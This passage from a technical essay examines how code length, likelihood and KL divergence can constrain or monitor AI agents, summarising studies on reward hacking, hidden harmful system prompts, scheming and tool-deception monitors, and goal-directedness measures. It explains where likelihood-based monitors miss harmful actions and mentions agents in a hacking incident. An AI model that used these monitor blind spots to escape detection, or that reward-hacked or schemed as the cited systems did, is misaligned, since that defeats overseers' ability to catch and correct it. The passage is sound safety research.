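The evidence comes from only seven runs, three with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four because the agent had learned to earn much less reward than the others. The experiment also does not test the premise about short descriptions, as they acknowledge. Silence is simple, but its simplicity is unrelated to its high reward. The agent also did not have to wait for an unprecedented event. The experiment does show that a real language model gives enough probability to a simple, unwanted pattern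 for an optimiser to find it and make it persist.

### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, a *pessimistic* imitator. It keeps a set of models that are still plausible given the data and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do.

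Suppose two models of a careful person are still plausible. One predicts that the person will reply to a message 90% of the time and delete it 10% of the time, while the other predicts a reply every time. The pessimistic imitator replies 90% of the time, never deletes the message, and asks for help the other 10% of the time. Any policy with a finite divergence from the imitator also never deletes the message. An ordinary mixture of the two models would leave deletion possible.

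If the plausible set includes a correct model of the trusted person, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A policy's KL divergence from the person is then no greater than its divergence from the imitator, so a KL budget that limits divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the person. One can make the set wide enough for this to hold with any chosen probability below one, but a wider set leads to more requests for help.

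Those requests do become rarer, because the cube of the probability of asking has a finite sum over all time. But the decline can be slow. A probability of 1/√t at step t would meet this condition and still produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. If no one is available to answer, the agent has to stop. The method may also hold a very capable agent back, because it discourages ideas the person would never have had, whether good or bad.

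The larger obstacle is that nobody knows a practical way to build this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues have not tested it in experiments. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the plausible set, but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, since the group might leave out the one model that matters. The guarantee also rules out only what the demonstrators never do. Some of the people who wrote ordinary pretraining text lie, steal and sabotage, so even a perfect pessimistic imitator of that text would leave such behaviour available to the optimiser.

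## Can likelihood under a pretrained model flag an agent's anomalous outputs?

Likelihood can pick out some unusual outputs, but by itself it is a poor way to detect bad behaviour. A long code only means that the model gave an output low probability, and many improbable outputs are harmless. Comparing how well two specific hypotheses explain the same outputs can work much better. In one experiment, a base model's likelihoods revealed a secret instruction that two chat models failed to detect when asked directly. But this took 30 answers and a good guess about what the instruction might be.

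### Four scores

A monitor based on likelihood needs a *reference model*, whose probabilities it uses to score another system's outputs. The reference is often the base model. At least four scores can come from such probabilities, and they answer different questions:

| Score | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Code length | −log2 reference(output) | How unexpected is the whole output? |
| Code length per token | code length / number of tokens | How unexpected is the average token? |
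| Log-likelihood ratio | log2 A(output) − log2 B(output) | Does model A or model B explain the output better? |
| KL divergence | average of log2 policy(output) − log2 reference(output) over many of the policy's outputs | How far has the whole policy moved from the reference? |

Total code length grows with the length of the text, so a long, routine report looks more unexpected than a short, bizarre one. Averaging over tokens removes this effect but can hide a short anomaly. For example, if an agent writes 2,000 tokens at 1 bit each, except for a strange 20-token command at 6 bits per token, the average rises only from 1 bit to 1.05.

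Anything that lowers an output's likelihood by the same factor under both models cancels out in their log-likelihood ratio. But the ratio shows only which model fits the output better, and both may fit it badly. KL divergence compares whole policies, so it can show that a policy has changed without showing which outputs account for the change.

### Why unlikely doesn't mean anomalous

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a typical run of 100 tosses has 90 heads and 10 tails, and takes 47 bits in the earlier 90/10 code. A run of 100 heads takes only 15 bits, at 0.15 bits per head. It is the most likely single sequence, so an alarm for long codes would never flag it. But the coin produces it only about once in 38,000 runs, so anyone who saw it would have reason to suspect that something had changed.

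Each run with exactly ten tails is far less likely than 100 heads, but there are about 17 trillion such runs, and together they have a probability of 13%. Information theorists call a sequence *typical* if its code length is close to the average for its source. A typicality test flags sequences whose code is much longer or shorter than that average, so it would flag the 100 heads. But it would miss 90 heads followed by 10 tails, because every run with ten tails has the same code length.

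This problem became well known through research on images. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) tested models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on.

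Reward-trained agents are likely to pose a similar problem. Their solutions to reasoning problems tend to have low perplexity under the base model, so a monitor that flags only low-likelihood outputs could score them as less anomalous than solutions written by people.

### Comparing two models

One remedy is to compare how likely an output is under a model of anomalies with how likely it is under a model of normal data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if both distributions are known, no other test catches more anomalies at the same false-alarm rate. In practice, nobody knows the distribution of all possible anomalies. Using likelihood alone amounts to assuming that anomalies are spread evenly over all possible strings, most of which are gibberish.

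Zhang and colleagues use the pretrained model as a stand-in for the distribution of anomalies, because it covers human language in general. They fine-tune a copy on the normal data and score each text by

pretrained(text) / fine-tuned(text)

In one set of tests, the normal data were posts from internet newsgroups, and the detector had to spot text from other collections. The measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal text. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect detector 1, and a perfectly backward one 0. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

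| Unfamiliar text | Likelihood alone | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Sentence pairs from a test of inference | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |

Text length probably explains most of the failures, since a single sentence usually has a shorter total code than a newsgroup post, even when the sentence is out of place. Reversing the score would fix the results for short texts but worsen the result for full reviews, so a developer would have to know what kind of anomaly to expect.

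The scores are perfect partly because the task is easy. An earlier method, based on distances inside a smaller language model, scored at least 0.990 on all three collections. Telling film reviews from newsgroup posts is also much easier than finding one bad action in a long trajectory.

For an agent, the equivalent would be fine-tuning a copy of the base model on approved trajectories. The ratio would then show whether an action resembles approved work more than text in general, but not whether the action is safe. A ratio between the agent and its starting model measures what training changed, including useful skills. For example, the Terminal-Bench trajectories with a ratio of 228 nats were successes.

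### Testing for a hidden intention

A monitor can also keep one model and compare two descriptions of the system that wrote the text. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gives a base model a transcript that opens with a short description of an AI assistant, followed by a question and the assistant's answer. The score is

log P(answer | description A, question) − log P(answer | description B, question)

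A positive score favours description A. Adding the scores of answers to different questions can turn many pieces of weak evidence into strong evidence. The method needs no training or labelled examples.

In the main safety test, Amram used a hidden system prompt to tell a chat model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, so it should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after getting $20 too much change. A filter removed answers with words such as "harm" or "secret", and a judge model removed any that seemed harmful or different from an ordinary assistant's.

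The base version of Olmo then scored the remaining answers under two system prompts, a neutral one and one describing a secretly harmful assistant. As a baseline, Amram gave both prompts to the chat model itself and to GPT-4.1 and asked them to choose which assistant had written each answer. Amram ran similar tests with prompts about loving owls or trains, and with lists of numbers in place of answers. The number lists come from research on *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output.

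| AUC with 30 outputs | Base model's likelihoods | Olmo, asked directly | GPT-4.1, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: secret harm or no hidden prompt | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Answers: owls or trains | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Numbers: owls or trains | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Numbers: owls or no hidden prompt | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Numbers: secret harm or secret friendship | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

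The likelihoods do better in every row, though in the last one they are at chance. However, an AUC of 0.02 means the chat model separated the two groups almost perfectly but scored them the wrong way round. Amram doesn't reverse such scores, because a real auditor would have no labels and so couldn't tell that they needed reversing.

Most of the power comes from combining scores across many number lists. A single list gave an AUC of only 0.62 for owls against trains. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, 30 lists should give about 0.95, close to the 0.96 that Amram found.

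Amram reports AUCs rather than error rates at a fixed threshold. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.94 would catch about 45% of the secretly harmful sets of answers while falsely flagging 1% of the ordinary ones. Setting that threshold would also be difficult, because the raw scores overstate the evidence and correcting them requires samples from the audited model under each of the two hypotheses.

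### What the likelihoods picked up

The comparison between secret harm and no hidden prompt could reflect the presence of a prompt rather than its content. When Amram described the assistant as having an unspecified hidden intention instead of as harmful, the AUC was still 0.95. The same vague description also perfectly separated owl-loving answers from ordinary ones, although the owl prompt contained no hidden intention.

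Better evidence comes from comparing secret harm with a secret desire for friendship, since both prompts had almost the same wording. The base model's likelihoods distinguished the two sets of answers with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4.1. So the likelihoods carry some information about the kind of intention, at least when the descriptions closely match the real prompts. With vaguer descriptions of a hidden harmful or benevolent intention, the AUC fell to between 0.56 and 0.61.

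An auditor usually has more than two possibilities to consider. Given six candidate prompts, the method identified the right one 50% of the time from ten answers and 56% from thirty, compared with 17% for guessing. But Amram had to leave out a prompt describing a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because the base model gave any chat model's text the highest likelihood under that prompt. This is a serious limitation because that prompt is the innocent explanation an auditor would most want to compare with every suspicion.

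A base model has an advantage as the reference because it may not need to come from the same family as the model being tested. In the test for secret harm, the base version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.82 on answers from Olmo, a different model family. Qwen's chat model scored only 0.61, even with the exact system prompts. Amram suggests that base models resemble one another because they learn from similar text, while later training makes models diverge.

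Amram presents the results as evidence for the *persona selection model*, the hypothesis that post-training selects a character the base model has already learned. The results show that an instruction to a chat model and a description given to a base model shift the models' wording in related ways. But the intentions came from system prompts, and reward training might leave different traces or none. Amram notes that audits relying only on the outputs of a model fine-tuned to have a narrow secret loyalty have largely failed.

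The experiment also produced no bad behaviour to detect. On separate questions that gave it a chance to do harm, the model prompted to be secretly harmful was no more harmful than the same model without the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that likelihood can reveal something about the instructions behind a text, but not that it can predict what a system will do.

### Failures missing from the training data

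*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests monitoring more directly. Its benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests whether monitors can catch types of failure that were missing from their training data. Existing monitors have already seen most known failures, so the researchers trained their own on a restricted set of conversations.

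Their basic monitor was a *guard model*, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They combined it with two detectors of unfamiliar text. One used average perplexity per token, measured by a pretrained model after fine-tuning on safe conversations. The other used the guard model's internal activations. It fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the activations from safe conversations and measured each new conversation's *Mahalanobis distance*,

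√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the new activation, μ the average and Σ the covariance, which describes how the activations normally vary. A deviation counts for more in a direction where safe conversations rarely vary. Half the squared distance, plus a constant, is the activation's code length in nats under the fitted distribution, so this detector also uses likelihood, but of activations rather than text.

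Feng and colleagues set every threshold so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations caused a false alarm. These are the results for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B:

| Conversations flagged (%) | Guard model | With perplexity | With activation distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
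| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of these seven | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0 | 10.9 | 98.4 | 97.8 |

The paper's averages are higher, at 38.8% for the guard model alone and 45.7% with both detectors, but they include an eighth set of unsafe conversations like those in the training data. The guard model alone caught 90.8% of that set.

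Adding perplexity improved detection of sycophancy, jailbreaks and scheming, but it hardly changed the result for insecure code and made the two kinds of tool deception harder to catch. Feng and colleagues found that flattery makes many tokens in a reply unexpected, while deception about a tool affects only a few, so averaging hides the effect. Code and tool calls also follow rigid formats, so their tokens may be more predictable on average than those in ordinary conversation. If so, their low perplexity would make them look normal, as with the run of 100 heads.

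The Swahili conversations were translations of safe ones, so a detector that flags whatever is unfamiliar raises false alarms on them. When Feng and colleagues added just 20 Swahili examples to the activation detector's data, its false alarm rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, with no change in average detection. This fix works only for kinds of novelty that developers have already found and checked.

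Unfamiliarity, measured by perplexity, was still useful as an extra signal. The best combination built on Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times larger. The main results don't include perplexity on its own, so they show only how much it adds to a trained classifier.

### Which direction of KL reveals a new habit

Reward hacking sometimes takes the form of a new habit, such as answering every problem with a bare guess. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that one direction of the KL divergence is much more sensitive to such habits than the other.

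Suppose a policy keeps its starting model's behaviour 95% of the time and follows a new habit the other 5%. KL(start||policy) can't exceed 0.051 nats, however strange the habit is, because it averages over the starting model's outputs, which almost never include the habit. KL(policy||start) averages over the policy's own outputs, so it is at least 0.49 nats if the starting model had a one-in-a-million chance of showing the habit, and at least 0.84 nats if the chance was one in a billion. KL(start||policy) is more sensitive when a policy drops an old habit, as with the models that stopped answering questions.

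Li and colleagues tested this by training two Qwen3 models with one reward at a time, for 300 steps and without a KL penalty. One reward was for correct answers. The others were easy to exploit, and included rewards for any answer under 200 tokens, any negative final answer, and any program that ran quickly.

| KL divergence per token | KL(policy‖start), exploitable reward | KL(policy‖start), correctness | KL(start‖policy), exploitable reward | KL(start‖policy), correctness |
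|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, short answers | 3.47 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answers | 4.25 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-4B, short answers | 4.18 | 1.01 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answers | 1.46 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B, fast programs | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

KL(policy||start) was higher for the exploitable reward in every comparison. For the smaller model, KL(start||policy) was no higher when short answers were rewarded than when correctness was, and for the larger model it was much lower.

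The absolute numbers would still be a poor way to detect exploitable rewards. Qwen3-4B moved by 1.01 when it learned to solve mathematics problems correctly, but by only 0.69 when rewarded just for fast programs. A threshold low enough to flag the exploitable programming reward would also flag legitimate training in mathematics. Li and colleagues use the measure only to compare rewards for the same task and choose which to prioritize when combining them in training. They caution that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what the designers want.

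Rare behaviour is also hard to detect, for the same reason that a KL limit does little to prevent it. A bad action whose frequency rises from one in a billion outputs to one in 10,000 adds only about 0.001 nats to the KL divergence, and an auditor would need about 10,000 samples to expect to see it once.

### Surprise in what an agent reads

Likelihood can also score the parts of a trajectory that an agent didn't write. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) measured the *surprisal* (code length) of the information that tools return to an agent. They used Qwen3-8B and 53 tasks from a simulated shop's customer service desk.

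In each task, the researchers altered the result of one order lookup. They replaced it with an error message, changed the order's status to a false but valid one, or changed the payment ID to one that did not belong to the customer. They scored each result per token, first with only the tool's specification as context and then with the whole conversation as well. The conversation normally makes a true result easier to predict, so it should help less when the result contradicts it.

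| Altered result | Less likely given the specification | Benefit of the conversation shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 of 53 cases | 45 of 53 cases |
| False order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
| False payment ID | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

The error message stood out clearly. The false payment ID was usually detectable if the correct one had appeared earlier in the conversation. It had in all 30 cases in which the benefit shrank. Detection of the false order status was close to chance. Spotting this error often required reasoning about the shop's rules, and no earlier text contained the correct value.

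The false status nevertheless changed the agent's most likely next action in 15 cases, either at that step or later. None of the new actions rechecked the order, and nine would have modified the shop's records. When an error message changed the most likely action, the new one was usually to look the information up again. The false status was therefore more likely than an error message to lead to an unwarranted change, even though it was the hardest alteration to detect.

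Xu and colleagues compared each altered result with the true one in the same conversation, but a monitor in use would have only one version, so these results don't give a false-alarm rate. They also replayed fixed sequences of actions rather than letting the agent continue, so they measured its immediate preferences and not whether it completed the task.

### Detectors that read internal states

Some detectors look for anomalies in a network's activations rather than in its text. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, do this with a reward model called InfoRM. It compresses each response into a representation that should keep only what matters to human preferences. In terms of mutual information, its training maximises

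I(representation; preference) − β × I(text; representation | preference)

so the representation earns credit for predicting which response people prefer and pays for other details of the text.

Miao and colleagues then measured each response's Mahalanobis distance from the responses of the model before reinforcement learning. Responses that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking were clear outliers, while most other responses from the trained policy stayed close to the original model's responses. The result held for four language models and fifteen datasets. The outliers didn't appear in an ordinary reward model, which suggests that the compression matters.

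To track hacking during training, Miao and colleagues measure the share of responses that are farther away than 99% of the original responses should be. They call this share the *Mahalanobis Outlier Probability*. About 1% of ordinary responses should exceed the threshold even without hacking, so a rising share is more informative than a single response above it. The labels are also a weakness, because GPT-4 assigned them by looking for common patterns of reward hacking and may have missed unfamiliar ones.

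*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is a more general approach that aims to detect when a model produces an output for an unusual internal reason, even if the output looks normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested it on models they had trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained names from one group and to use a faulty rule when it contained names from another. The detectors were trained on easy questions with correct answers, then tested on whether they could detect the faulty rule on harder questions.

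The best average AUC was 0.94 for Mistral 7B but 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked well on every task. Detection was generally easier on arithmetic, while many of the scores for Llama on other subjects were close to chance. An earlier version of the test used just two names, and detection was mostly easier there, probably because the detectors could respond to the names instead of the reasoning.

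On questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer, the best detector had an AUC of 0.93 for Mistral and 0.81 for Llama. The likelihood of the answer alone could not have distinguished those cases, because the answers were the same. Detecting such cases is the main advantage of reading internal states, but it requires access to activations and examples of normal reasoning. Johnston and colleagues consider current methods too unreliable for high-stakes use.

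Trained classifiers, such as the guard model in MOOD, learn to recognise harm directly. They work well on familiar failures but poorly on many new ones. Feng and colleagues found that training on more types of failure helped with some unseen types, but not consistently. Anomaly detectors don't need examples of harm, but they can't distinguish unfamiliar outputs that are harmful from those that are harmless.

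### Ordinary harm and harmless novelty

Likelihood measures how expected an action is in its context, not how harmful its consequences are. An agent cleaning up a server might write "delete the old logs" or "delete the old backups". If the reference model gives "backups" a probability of 5% at that point, the dangerous choice has a surprisal of only 4.3 bits. A random identifier of eight lower-case letters and digits has a surprisal of about 41 bits but may be harmless.

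Harmful actions are especially hard to detect by likelihood when they use common words, valid formats and familiar commands. For example, a pretrained model has probably seen a great deal of insecure code. Even an unprecedented action can have a fairly high likelihood, because a model trained to imitate assigns some probability to simple new behaviour. Harmless outputs can also look highly anomalous if they use an unusual language, a new software package or an original solution.

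Both problems are worse with agents. Agents often work in unfamiliar environments, where many normal actions are unexpected, and a few ordinary words can have large consequences when an agent runs them as a command.

### How many alarms would be correct?

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if bad behaviour is rare. Suppose one step in 10,000 is bad, and a detector catches 90% of bad steps while wrongly flagging 1% of good ones. In a million steps:

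| | Steps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 90 |
| Good | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

The calculation can also be done in bits. The initial odds that a step is bad are about 1 to 10,000, so it takes 13.3 bits of evidence to make a bad step as likely as a good one. An alarm is 90 times more likely on a bad step than on a good one, which provides only 6.5 bits.

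Long trajectories also make false alarms more likely. If false alarms occur independently at 1% of steps, a harmless trajectory of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one. Harmless but unusual text can raise the rate further. If 1% of conversations were in a language that a detector flagged 98% of the time, they would nearly double a 1% false-alarm rate.

Adding up evidence across outputs, as Amram did, helps when the cause affects many of them. A hidden system prompt can influence all 30 answers, but a monitor has only one chance to notice a single harmful command. Averaging that command with 29 ordinary ones would weaken the signal.

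A likelihood score may still be useful for deciding which steps to examine more closely. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the steps flagged by both would include 81 of the 100 bad steps and about 100 good ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two likelihood-based detectors would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second check would have to examine something else, such as what the action would do if it ran.

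## Can code length show that a system has goals?

Code length can show that a goal summarises a system's behaviour well, but only after an observer has decided which goals to consider and what to compare them with. Without such limits the test rules nothing out, because every behaviour maximises some utility function. The formal measures have so far worked mainly in small grid worlds. To work out what OpenAI's agents were trying to achieve in a hacking incident in July 2026, investigators relied on the agents' messages, their written reasoning, and what they did once they had the answers.

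### What a goal has to save

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to treat something as having goals when doing so helps to predict it. Code length measures how much it helps. Suppose a system makes ten choices, each among four options. An observer who considers every option equally likely needs 2 bits to record each choice, or 20 bits in total. If assuming a goal lets the observer assign a probability of 0.97 to each choice the system actually makes, recording all ten takes about 0.4 bits, a saving of about 19.6 bits.

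The observer also has to state the goal. Picking it from a list of 1,000 equally plausible goals takes 10 bits, which leaves a net saving of 9.6. Picking it from a list of a million takes about 20 bits, so the code would be slightly shorter without it. Exceptions also reduce the saving. If the goal gave one of the ten choices a probability of only 0.01, the saving would drop to 13 bits, before subtracting the bits needed to state the goal. A longer record can justify a longer description of the goal, since 100 well-predicted choices would save 196 bits.

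A saving in code length is evidence of a goal only if the goal predicts the system's choices better than other short descriptions do, as well as better than random guessing. If the system chose option A all ten times, for example, the rule "always A" predicts those choices as well as the goal does.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. The system can be described as an *agent*, by what it optimises, or as a *device*, by a rule that turns inputs into outputs. A falling stone is better described as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo is better described as an agent, because its rule is an enormous list of weights, whereas the goal of winning at Go is short to state. A thermostat is a borderline case,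 because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

Orseau and colleagues compute the probability that a weighted mixture of agents would produce the observed behaviour, and do the same for a mixture of devices. If both kinds of system are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent) = agents' probability / (agents' probability + devices' probability)

Each bit by which the agents' code is shorter therefore doubles the odds that the system is an agent.

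They tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of mistakes. A device reacts only to its last move and the cell in front of it. The device mixture learns habits as it goes: in a new situation each of the four moves has a probability of 1/4, and a move that it has seen once in that situation has a probability of 2/5. The cost of stating the rule is thus part of the code. Converted to bits, the results were:

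| Behaviour | Code length as a device | Code length as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turning at walls | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Changing target midway | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The straight route favours an agent by 9.9 bits, or odds of more than 900 to 1. Even the slow route counts as the work of an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach.

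The verdicts depend on which descriptions the observer allows, though. Describing the path that changes target as an agent's takes 43.7 bits if agents can switch goals. If they must keep one goal, it takes 132.9 bits, and the device becomes the better explanation. The random path has a 92% probability of coming from a device, but that probability only compares the two descriptions. Both are poor, since they are longer than the 200 bits that plain guessing would need.

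The two kinds of description are harder to compare when they are more general. If a device can be any program, it can contain a planner that works out the best action for a given goal. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the fixed length of that planner. Conversely, any device can be described as an agent by defining a utility function that rewards it for doing exactly what its rule says, which also adds a fixed length. With unlimited computation, the lengths of the two descriptions therefore differ by at most a constant, although the constant may be large.

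Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to slow programs, which penalizes a device that plans. But this can make everything look like an agent, because planning by their agents isn't penalized. To compensate, they propose counting the length of the utility function twice. That may be reasonable, but it shows how much the answer depends on the choice of penalties.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

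Instead of comparing agents with devices, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than uniform random choice does. To get predictions from a utility function, they assume as little as possible about the system's competence. For each level of average utility, they take the most random policy that reaches it. When there is a single decision, that policy has the form

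probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

Here β measures how reliably the system picks better actions, with zero for random choice and infinity for perfect choice. (In the earlier formula for the KL-penalised optimum, β was a penalty, so a larger value had the opposite effect.) Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever β predicts the behaviour best:

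MEG = highest average of Σ [ln predicted probability of the action − ln(1 / number of options)]

The sum runs over all the decisions. This is the average number of nats that the goal saves compared with a uniform code.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 80%. Its average code length is 0.50 nats, compared with 0.69 for a uniform guess, and MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two options.

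A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MEG shows that the cheese affects the mouse's behaviour, but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it. The earlier chess program would also keep its score after one reversed sign changed its aim from winning to losing. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. As the agent acted at random more often, MEG fell towards zero. The paper then enlarged the target from one square to four and measured the best policy for each version. MEG for the true reward fell as the target grew, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score stayed higher when a small neural network searched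 for the utility function that best predicted the policy. The policy always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal described it better than its actual reward did.

Unlike the arithmetic at the start of this section, MEG counts the bits a goal saves without subtracting the bits needed to state it. If the search covers a rich enough set of utility functions, any system that acts predictably gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative. They avoid the problem by defining goals over other variables, such as the mouse's position. Orseau and colleagues instead penalize complicated goals.

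The score then depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. If a system pursues something the observer didn't think to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if actions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. An observer therefore can't tell from a high score whether the system ultimately pursues an outcome or only needs it along the way.

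The choice of a uniform baseline matters just as much for language models. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 commands, and assuming a particular goal gives the command it actually chose a probability of 50%. Compared with a uniform guess, assuming the goal saves about 9 bits. But if a base model without the goal already gives that command 40%, because people often type it at that point, assuming the goal saves only about 0.3 bits more. Using the base model as the baseline would avoid counting ordinary habits as evidence of a goal, but it would also hide any goal that the base model already imitates, so neither baseline is right for every purpose.

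MEG also has practical limits. An observer can't calculate it from a record alone, because the calculation requires running other policies in the same environment. This may be infeasible in large environments, and MacDermott and colleagues' experiments were small. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment.

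### Every utility function is a code

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes optimising for a goal as changing the world so that it takes fewer bits to describe in a fixed code. For instance, if the code gives houses shorter descriptions than piles of lumber, building a house from the lumber reduces the number of bits needed.

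Any utility function over a finite set of outcomes gives such a code. One sets

probability of an outcome ∝ exp(α × utility)

for any positive α. Suppose a tidy room has a utility of 2, a lived-in one 1 and a messy one 0. If each unit of utility doubles the probability, the three outcomes have probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and code lengths of 0.8, 1.8 and 2.8 bits. Tidying a messy room raises utility by 2 and shortens its description by 2 bits. Maximising average utility is then the same as minimising average code length.

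Pretraining also minimises average code length but, as Leon Lang observes in a review of the post, machine learning usually adjusts a model to match the world, whereas an agent of this kind adjusts the world to match a model.

The identity is correct, but it holds for every utility function, so it can't be used to single one out. A falling stone also shortens the description of the world under a code that assigns shorter descriptions to states with stones on the ground. The identity doesn't determine which code to use, and the description length doesn't include the bits needed to specify the code. Despite the post's title, the length being minimized is code length under a chosen distribution, not the length of the shortest program.

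A commenter called localdeity raises a further problem, using the example of a world with 2^100 possible states. An agent dislikes a random quarter of them and likes the rest equally. Specifying a state takes 100 bits, and specifying one that the agent likes takes 99.58. The agent may care enormously whether it gets a state it likes or one it dislikes, but reaching a state it likes narrows the possibilities by less than half a bit.

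Wentworth hoped to prove the stronger claim that a system which steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. A proof would connect a system's behaviour with its internal structure. Thomas Kwa pointed out in the comments that Wentworth had not yet proved the claim, and offered $5,000 for a proof.

### Every policy has an implicit reward

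Something similar happens with reward-trained models. Solving the reweighting formula for the reward, as in its derivation, gives

implicit reward(output) = β × (ln policy(output) − ln base(output))

plus a constant that is the same for every output to a given prompt. In the earlier example with three answers and β at 0.5, the correct answer gets an implicit reward of 0.59 and the two wrong ones −0.41. The gap of 1 matches the real reward.

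But the calculation yields a reward even if training used none or didn't reach the optimum. It works for any policy whose outputs all have some probability under the base model, including one trained to imitate a style of writing or altered at random. β is also arbitrary if nobody knows how the policy arose, and doubling it doubles every reward.

The implicit reward can correctly describe how the policy changed and still rank two actions in the opposite order from the designers' reward. Che and colleagues' models stopped answering questions that they would have got right, although a correct answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned 0. If training lowers the probability of answering such a question from 99% to 1%, then with β at 0.05 the implicit reward for answering is 0.46 below the one for abstaining.

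The implicit reward also doesn't compress anything by itself, because writing it down takes the probabilities of both models, so it is no shorter than the policy it explains. It becomes informative only if someone can find a short description that reproduces most of it.

### Searching the log-ratio for a summary

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such a summary. They run a fine-tuned model and its base model on the same ordinary web text. At every position, they subtract the base model's logits (the raw scores a model converts into token probabilities) from the fine-tuned model's. They record the tokens with the largest increases, then list those that appear most often across all positions. Within one position, logit differences rank tokens in the same order as log-probability differences, so the method amounts to finding the tokens with the highest implicit reward.

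One test model had learned false facts about baking cakes and about comments in Python code. A version of the method that groups tokens by where they increase together put "Cake", "culinary" and the Chinese word for baking in one group, and "Script" and "Code" in another. A third group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

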